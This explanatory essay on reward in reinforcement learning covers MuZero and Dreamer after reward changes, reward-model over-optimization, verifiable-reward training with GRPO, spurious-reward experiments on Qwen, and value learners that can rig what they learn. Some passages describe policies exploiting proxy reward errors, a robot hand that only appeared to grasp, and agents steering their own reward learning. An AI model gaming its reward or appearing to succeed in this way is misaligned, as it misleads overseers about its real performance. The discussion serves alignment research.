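Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search, which explores many possible sequences of actions from the current situation. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation starts at $s^0$ and follows actions through the tree until it reaches one the search has not tried there before. At every step it picks the action with the highest score, which is the average return that earlier simulations found for that action plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions the policy favours and shrinks as the search tries them more often.

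At the untried action, $g$ supplies a reward and a new latent state, and $f$ supplies the value of that state. For a path of $l$ steps, the estimated return from the root of the tree is

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

The search adds this estimate to the running average for the first action on the path. For each later action, it adds to that action's average an estimate that counts only the rewards from that point on. MuZero then chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each possible move.

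Every number in $G$ is a prediction, and the network does not take the real reward as an input. Once training has stopped, switching off the reward signal would therefore not change how MuZero chooses its moves.

### Where the real reward comes in

The real reward matters during training. MuZero stores its games, picks a moment from one of them, and runs $g$ forward through the next $K = 5$ actions that it actually took. It then compares its predictions with what happened:

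$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ E_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u_{t+k}) + E_{\text{value}}(v^k, z_{t+k}) + E_{\text{policy}}(p^k, \pi_{t+k}) \Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Each of the first three terms measures the gap between a target and a prediction, and the last one keeps the parameters $\theta$ from growing too large. The targets are as follows:

- For the predicted reward $r$, the target is $u$, the reward that the environment actually gave.
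- For the value $v$, the target in Atari games is $z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$, which adds up the next $n = 10$ real rewards and the search's own estimate $\nu$ of everything after them.
- For the policy $p$, the target is $\pi$, the share of simulations that the search spent on each action.

With the discount factor of 0.997 that Schrittwieser and colleagues used, the estimate $\nu$ keeps 97% of its weight after ten steps. MuZero therefore trains its value predictions partly on its own earlier estimates. Its reward predictions are always trained on observed rewards.

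Board games give a reward only at the end, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore omit the reward term from the training loss for these games and train the value to predict the final result. MuZero has no trained reward predictor for chess, so everything it learns about winning is in its value and policy.

AlphaZero's search uses a simulator that detects when a game is over and who has won. MuZero's search doesn't get this information, so it can continue past the end of a game. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) gives an example from Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The search continued after Black had won and simulated a move that gave White five in a row as well, but the predicted value still favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end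 of the game.

Except in board games, MuZero uses reward in two places. The environment supplies $u$ during training, and the agent uses its own prediction $r$ to plan. Developers control $u$ directly, but changing $u$ can affect $r$ only through further training.

### Reversing a reward after training

Suppose that a trained MuZero agent stands at a fork. One way leads in a single step to an exit worth 2. On the other way, the agent picks up a coin worth 10 on its second step and reaches an exit worth 2 on its third. If the discount rate is 0.9 and the search looks two steps ahead, the coin route has an estimated return of

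$$G = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 2 = 10.62$$

The direct exit has an estimated return of 2, so the agent goes for the coin.

The developers change the coin's reward to −10, which makes the true value of the coin route −7.38. A planner that used the actual reward function would take the direct exit from then on, but MuZero plans with its reward predictor, which still outputs 10, so the agent takes the coin as before. Its model of how to reach the coin is still accurate, and its only error is the coin's predicted reward. The agent then receives −10, which becomes a training target. For simplicity, suppose that one round of training follows each coin and closes a fifth of the gap between the predicted and observed reward.

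| Coins taken since the change | Predicted reward for a coin | Estimated return, coin route | Estimated return, direct exit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.62 | 2 | coin |
| 1 | 6 | 7.02 | 2 | coin |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.14 | 2 | coin |
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.84 | 2 | exit |

After three coins the agent behaves correctly, but it still predicts a reward of +0.24 for a coin instead of −10. It no longer takes coins, so it gets no more evidence about them unless it explores. If the reward at both exits later fell to 1 and the agent learned this, it would take another coin, because $0.9 \times 0.24 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.03$.

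Real training would take longer because MuZero learns from stored games, most of which would date from before the change. MuZero's learned values would also still reflect the old reward. Suppose the agent is further back and its search stops two steps short of the fork. The sum $G$ then includes no reward for the coin, only the value of the place where the search stopped. MuZero learned that value, $0.81 \times 10.62 = 8.6$, when coins were good, and correcting the reward predictor would not change it.

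The policy also encodes the old goal. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020), MuZero agents used search during training but afterwards acted directly from the policy. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the full agent 100%, their median score over eight tasks was 90.3%, so they pursued reward well without using the reward predictor when acting. Scores were much lower on some tasks, including 55.5% on a small Go board and 32.6% on swinging up a jointed pendulum.

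Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, ran a real experiment of this kind, although they lowered a reward instead of reversing it. They used a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The reward was 4 for reaching the top and 2 for coming to rest at the bottom. Once the agent had learned the task, they cut the reward at the top to 1. They first let the agent train only near the top, in an area the car could not leave, so that it could discover the new reward but learn nothing else. Then they let it train everywhere and measured how long it took to start heading for the bottom.

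An ideal planner would switch to the bottom at once, because it already knows how to get there and has just learned that the top gives less reward. Van Seijen and colleagues score agents by regret, which counts the training steps in the last phase, weighted by how often the agent still fails to reach the better goal. An ideal planner's regret would be zero. MuZero's was 2,240 with the best of six settings and 6,120 with the worst. Sarsa(λ), a standard method that learns no model of its environment, had a regret of 7,300.

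When a reward changes, MuZero makes some use of what it already knows, but much less than it could. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, attribute part of this failure to MuZero updating values only for situations on the paths it has travelled. A car confined to the hilltop, for example, never revisits the rest of the track. They tested this explanation on simple agents that store a separate entry for each state. An agent that updated the values of randomly chosen states adapted to the new reward, while an otherwise identical agent that updated only its current state did not.

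### What the latent state has to represent

MuZero's knowledge depends on reward, whereas in RLHF the learned reward depends on knowledge the base model already has. MuZero's latent state starts out random, and only errors in predicted reward, value and policy shape it. The targets for value and policy also derive from rewards, as de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing MuZero Models*.

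Nothing trains the latent state to reproduce what the agent sees. AIXI rejects any program that predicts an observation wrongly, but a MuZero model that gets the colour of the sky wrong loses nothing if the colour never affects the score. Reward therefore selects what MuZero learns about the world. (Amir and colleagues proposed something similar for people and animals, whose goals in their theory help determine what the states are.)

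A model of this kind aims at value equivalence, which means that it gives the right values even if it describes the environment wrongly in other ways. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, take the definition from work by Christopher Grimm and others. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a value to each state. A learned model with transitions $\tilde P$ and rewards $\tilde R$ is value equivalent to the environment for one step if, for every state $s$, every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$,

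$$\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\big[\tilde R(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big] = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

Both sides are the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, one computed with the model and the other with the real environment. A related condition, proper value equivalence, requires the model to give the correct long-run value of every policy in $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains all deterministic policies, planning with such a model is guaranteed to find the best policy.

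The real rewards appear in this definition, so whether a model counts as accurate depends on the goal. Suppose the hall in the robot example has a lamp that is sometimes on and affects neither the doors nor the rewards. A model that omits the lamp is still value equivalent. If the designer then decides to reward the robot only for entering the kitchen while the lamp is on, the same model can't represent the new goal. A reward head that takes the model's latent state as input would give the same output whether the lamp was on or off, just as a scalar head gives a real and an invented citation the same score if the base model represents them identically.

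How much MuZero leaves out depends on how much of the world affects its reward. De Vries and colleagues trained it on Mountain Car with a latent state of only four numbers. The plotted latent states largely reproduced the two-dimensional layout of the true state, which is the car's position and velocity, although the loss had no term for matching the true state. Both quantities affect how soon the car reaches the goal, so predicting value requires both. But the layout was warped. Some states with similar positions and velocities were far apart in the latent space because their values differed, and states with similar values were close together.

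De Vries and colleagues also found that $g$ and $h$ gave inconsistent latent states. They took a successful run and computed its latent states in two ways, once by applying $h$ to the real observation at each step and once by applying $h$ only to the first observation and then using $g$ to predict the rest. The two paths should coincide, but they ended up in different regions of the latent space. The loss compares only the rewards, values and policies that the network computes from latent states, so it does not force the states to match.

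### How reliable the learned model is

He et al. tested how well MuZero predicts the consequences of actions it would not normally take. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then gave each agent's model a sequence of actions and compared the discounted sum of its predicted rewards with the discounted sum those actions would actually earn. The test left out the value function, so any error came from $g$, either in the reward prediction itself or in the latent state from which $g$ computed it.

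For one or two steps of the agent's usual behaviour, the model's predictions were almost perfect. The errors grew with the number of steps, even within the five or ten steps used in training, and were larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the policies the same agents followed later, so an early model would often fail to rank a better policy higher.

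The errors limited what planning could achieve. To see how much the model contributes on its own, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates in the search with random play inside the model. When they also removed the policy's suggestions, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only to some extent in Cart Pole. With the suggestions, it did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. They conclude that, besides saving time, the policy keeps the search among actions where the model is fairly accurate.

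MuZero's model is least reliable for actions that its policy rarely suggests. An agent with a new goal often needs to take those actions, which limits how far a developer could change MuZero's goal while keeping its knowledge. A chess program with a simulator doesn't have this problem, because the simulator is equally accurate for good and bad moves.

Hamrick and colleagues also trained the latent state to predict observations, by adding a term to the loss for reconstructing the observation at each imagined step. They tested this on five tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a small version of Ms. Pac-Man. Final performance barely changed, although the agent started improving sooner in four of the five tasks and the model became somewhat more accurate. The latent states learned through training on reward are therefore good enough for earning that reward. They did not test changing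 the reward after training, when the extra information about the world would be most likely to help.

Guei and colleagues made a similar addition, training MuZero together with a decoder that turned its latent states back into pictures. They did this for 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for positions like those in recent games but became blurred after many imagined moves. In the Atari games, the outlines were mostly right, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pac-Man. In all five games, the decoded pictures were worse for positions from early in training, which the finished agent would rarely reach.

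These pictures overstate how much an ordinary MuZero agent represents, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder and the rest of the network together. The network was therefore trained partly to produce latent states from which observations could be reconstructed, which Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require. The ball's absence from the Breakout pictures is also hard to interpret. The agent played well, which requires hitting the ball, so the latent state probably contained some information about the ball that the decoder did not draw.

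### Dreamer

Dreamer is a series of agents that also plan with latent states but train them mainly to predict observations. *MuDreamer* (2024) summarises the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model, the part that predicts what will happen, learns to forecast the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also has to reconstruct the screen image from the latent state, so that state must carry all the information about the image. A separate network, the reward head, predicts the reward from the latent state. The policy and the value function then learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates, so a Dreamer agent, like MuZero, learns to act on its own forecast of reward.

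The reward head must predict rewards of very different sizes, since one game awards single points and another thousands. DreamerV3 handles this by predicting rewards on a compressed scale, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the algorithm uses the same settings for every benchmark.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) tested how much the second version, DreamerV2, relies on reward to learn its latent state. Normally, errors in the predicted reward train both the reward head and the latent state. In the experiment, they trained only the reward head. Across 55 Atari games, scores rose in 15, fell in 22 and stayed level in 18, so DreamerV2 needed little from reward to learn a useful latent state. The paper suggests that some scores improved because the representations were less specific to rewards the agent had already met, and so generalised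 better to new situations. The same experiment is impossible on MuZero, because its latent state learns only from errors in reward, value and policy.

Dreamer 4 also separates the two kinds of learning in time. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes three stages, which follow the same order as in RLHF. The developers first train the world model on videos and records of the actions taken in them. They then fine-tune it to predict rewards and choose actions, giving it a code for the task at hand. Finally, they improve the policy by trial and error inside the imagined world.

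*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of Dreamer 4 in which the predicted reward can't influence the predicted video while the model is running. The reward head and the policy read from a few positions in the network that can draw on everything else, but the part that predicts the video can't read those positions. Training can still connect the two, since developers may let errors in the predicted reward adjust the video-predicting part. The study compares a version trained this way with one trained without reward.

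Knowing about the world independently of reward does not make the learned reward easy to change. Wan and colleagues put DreamerV2 through their version of the test with the lowered reward. A jointed arm could reach for either of two targets, and they cut the reward for one from 4 to 1 while the other stayed at 2. The agent again trained for a while only near the target that had changed. It did not adapt, and the reason depended on what the researchers did with its stored experience:

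- If they kept all of it, the agent went on learning from old records in which the first target paid 4, and the reward head continued to overestimate that target.
- If they cleared it, the reward head learned the new reward correctly but lost what it had learned about rewards everywhere else, including at the second target.

The second failure is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from old examples when it trains on new ones. The arm's dynamics stayed the same, and the reward had changed in only one place. Changing one part of the learned goal still damaged the rest, because the same parameters produce the forecasts for all places.

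A later method discards old records only from the area where new ones are arriving. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that DreamerV2 adapted to the new reward with this method on a version of the same arm task. So the failure came from how the agent learned from its records, and the latent state contained enough information for the new goal.

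### Source, storage and variation in the two designs

The goal in both MuZero and Dreamer comes from a separate source. The programmers of an Atari game decided what earns points, and neither agent can change that. The goal is more cleanly separated here than in the endogenous reward of Li and colleagues. But both agents plan with a learned copy of the reward, which can be wrong or out of date, as in the coin example.

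MuZero does not store its goal separately. The function $g$ produces both the predicted reward and the next latent state, and the value and policy also contain the goal in a different form. If someone found the output that predicts the coin's reward and flipped its sign, the agent would choose differently at the fork. But farther from the coin, where the search stops before reaching it, the old value estimates would still lead the agent towards it.

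Dreamer comes closer to storing the goal separately from knowledge of the world. If developers stop reward errors from influencing the latent state, as in the DreamerV2 experiment, then everything the agent learns directly from reward is in the reward head, the value function and the policy, which are all separate from the world model. The agent's knowledge still depends indirectly on its goal, because an agent that seeks reward collects most of its data in rewarding places. Dreamer 4 avoids much of this dependence by learning from recorded videos first.

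In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) describes a main advantage of world models as letting developers give an agent a new reward function without making it relearn how the world works. This fits Dreamer fairly well, since developers could keep the world model, add a new reward head and train a new policy in imagination. Successor features offer a stronger version of this advantage, because in Dreamer the policy and value function have to be retrained. In MuZero, the same change would work only if the new reward depended on things that had also mattered for the old one, and training on the new reward would also alter the latent state.

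A world model trained to predict observations may also lack what a new goal requires. A loss that measures error over a whole image gives little weight to a small object, even if the goal depends on it. In Breakout, the ball covers only a few pixels, so a model could leave it out of every predicted frame and still have a low error.

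## What still comes from outside the learned reward

MuZero's reward predictor is wrong whenever its prediction differs from the reward the game gives. A reward model for text can also be wrong, so something outside it must determine the right score. This is usually people's judgement, which developers can collect for only a tiny fraction of the responses the model will score.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Deleting the problem from the input changed the scores little. They also had one of the models pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four tests, the chosen solutions were right 66.5% of the time when the model could see the problem and 66.1% when it could not, compared with 64.4% without any selection. Putting random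 numbers into the problem changed the scores much more than deleting it. The reward models therefore seem to check mainly whether the text is consistent, although their developers wanted them to measure whether the solution is correct.

If a system's goal were simply whatever its reward model outputs, any change to the policy that raised its score would be an improvement and could not count as a defect.

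### Over-optimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers had often seen policies get worse by human standards while their reward-model scores kept rising, but measuring this carefully would have required a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

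They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both cases, they measured how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the initial policy by the KL divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

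$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement in the gold reward, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimization then reduces it. Both coefficients depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, values chosen only for illustration, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 1.67$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. The gold reward there is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 0.83$ standard deviations above the initial policy's average.

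| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these coefficients, the response with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is barely better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Both the improvement and the decline take more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-$n$, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization in the two methods.

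Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy will then, on average, score one point above average on the gold model. Selecting for a higher proxy score therefore still raises the gold score, but only by half as much.

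Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving towards responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. These responses are unlabelled, so their rewards depend heavily on the base model.

Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

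Collecting new labels from the outside source during training should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into $k$ rounds, each with a new proxy trained on fresh labels, would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \ln k$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be added together.

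The outside standard in this experiment was a neural network built on a language model. It counted as outside because no change to the proxy or the policy could affect it. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because people sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would still have been wrong about what the people wanted.

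### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy has a KL budget of $K$ and there are $M$ comparisons, its average gain $\Delta$ over the initial policy satisfies

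$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second limit comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. In this model, the labels contain no information about any other response, so no method can do better than picking the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If $p$ is 1%, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and 10 million allow at most 4.9. With 100,000 comparisons, raising $K$ above 7.6 doesn't raise the limit and risks over-optimization.

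To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. A curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variance. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\ln M$ did almost as well (99.0% compared with 99.2%), while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. The experiment therefore supports steeply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports the exact formula. When the researchers randomly flipped a third of the labels, the fit was slightly worse, at about 95% to 96%.

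The good fit is a little surprising, since real reward models generalise from labelled responses to unlabelled ones, which the theory mostly leaves out. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so they did not test whether the formula holds when a policy learns. Over-optimization does not require a separate reward model, and they cite 2024 work by Rafailov and others that found the same rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO.

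### Rewards from automatic checkers

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned reward model. A program can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code on unit tests, which check whether it produces the right outputs. As in chess, a few lines of code are enough to define success. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits RLVR with driving the recent generation of reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and Kimi-K2, a Chinese model.

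A popular RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from them.

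DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-known example of training with rule-based rewards. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, its rewards came from predefined rules about accuracy and format. DeepSeek said it didn't use a learned reward model on reasoning tasks because the policy might learn to exploit the reward model's errors during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model would take extra resources and complicate the process. Later in R1's training, DeepSeek did use learned reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, for which it had no checker.

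Writing a checker can also involve choices about what to reward. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated arithmetic problems whose answers often had many decimal places. The policy almost never matched them exactly, so a reward of 1 or 0 taught it very little. They replaced this with

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

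where $a$ is the policy's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75. Someone had to decide that this near miss deserves three-quarters of the reward.

A checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained with such a checker. With more attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME competition, the model found the right final answer to more and more of them. The share of problems it solved by correct reasoning was much lower, and levelled off at close to 64 attempts.

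The proposed remedy is to reward reasoning according to a written rubric, but if a language model applies the rubric, the reward again depends on what a network has learned. A reward that covers more of an answer's quality is harder to compute without a learned judge.

When a simple check is enough to score the policy's answers, the goal is separate in every sense during training. People supply the correct answers, a small program stores the scoring rule, and developers can edit either one without changing the policy's parameters. This makes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses such checks, a good test of how much an external reward determines what a policy learns.

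### Random rewards that improved test scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with each reward.

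| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. These figures are unchanged in the latest version, from February 2026.

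Other model families mostly did not respond this way. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Models from the same family usually behaved alike, which suggests that pretraining explains much of the difference between families.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it learned in pretraining, seems especially important. Before training on the spurious rewards, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training on any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more.

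Shao and colleagues then encouraged the habit by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code is not the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still helped Qwen on MATH-500 when only answers without Python could earn the reward.

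### How a random reward can have a direction

With random rewards, the advantages average out to zero, so training should push each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the bias to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of updates, typically to 20% either way. Once a probability has moved past the limit, GRPO ignores further pushes in that direction but still applies pushes in the opposite direction.

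For a token that starts at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and clipping pulls the probability back if it crosses either one. Wu and colleagues point out that a token that starts at 85% would have to exceed 102% before clipping pulled it down, which is impossible, so clipping can only pull it up. Clipping therefore favours tokens the model was already very likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains, and results varied by chance from run to run. Chen and colleagues doubt that the clipping bias itself can teach a policy anything useful. By their calculations, it is too weak to do so and instead makes the policy's answers less varied. They also find that less variety alone doesn't guarantee better scores.

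### Whether the model remembered the answers

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the remaining text exactly 54.6% of the time. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any of the problems.

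They then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers over right ones quickly destroyed the model's ability. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, which was written after their models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

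Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B getting used to the standard chat format, which it had handled badly at first. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the researchers behind the original study, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without training, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

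Memorisation may not explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues report such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, as well as in Qwen-Math. However, they tested mainly on MATH-500, and they cite work by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network and argues that training activates memorised answers. But it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion.

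Shao and colleagues have changed their interpretation somewhat. In 2025, they suggested that RLVR was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pretraining, but left the exact mechanism open. In the *Spurious Rewards* paper at ICML 2026, they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements" and attribute them to clipping, which amplifies the model's existing habits. They recommend that future experiments include random rewards as a control. This account is compatible with Wu and colleagues' criticism, because a model is also very likely to write an answer it has memorised.

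A random reward has a separate source but contains no information about any goal. The direction of the change therefore came from the training algorithm and from what Qwen had already learned. Correct rewards taught Qwen something more. Like random rewards, they made Qwen write more code at first, but its use of code later fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Training with random and correct rewards led to fairly similar scores on MATH-500, but the results differed more on problems Qwen had never seen.

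## When an agent can influence what its reward model learns

When developers train a policy on problems with known answers, they fix the answers before training starts, so the policy cannot change what counts as correct. But an agent that learns its reward function while it acts can affect the evidence it learns from, so its goal may depend on its own behaviour, even if people supply all the evidence.

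### Value learners

Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011), because he expected agents that only maximise reward to work against people's goals. His value learner starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, rather than one fixed function, and updates it on evidence. A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, explains how it picks an action. The agent considers every future history of actions and observations that could follow, and scores each one with an average of the utility functions, weighted by how probable each function would be if that history happened.

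*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes agents that treat each reward as evidence about the true utility function. Such an agent has one probability distribution over how the world behaves and what rewards it gives, and another over utility functions, so its knowledge and goal are stored separately.

However, the agent's actions help determine which history happens, and the history determines which utility function it ends up with. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values in this way is also selecting them.

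### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this selection is harmless. They define a reward-learning process $\rho$ as a rule that assigns a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to every reward function $R$, given a complete history $h$. The agent has a prior $\xi$ over the environments $\mu$ it might be in. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

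$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

This is Dewey's rule in different notation. A policy can raise $V$ by earning more under a given reward function, or by raising the probability of histories whose reward function is easier to satisfy.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The reward function for banking, $R_B$, gives a reward of 10, while the one for medicine, $R_D$, gives only 1 because success in medicine is harder.

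A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only finding out a fact about its environment, and that fact fixes the reward. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every $R$ and $h$

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

A process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the expected outcome of learning. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average reward function after history $h$. For every partial history $h_m$, the sum

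$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h)$$

must then be the same for all policies $\pi$.

Whether the child's learning has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Expected reward function if the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents will say "banker" or both will say "doctor", with equal odds | $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$ | $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$ | uninfluenceable |
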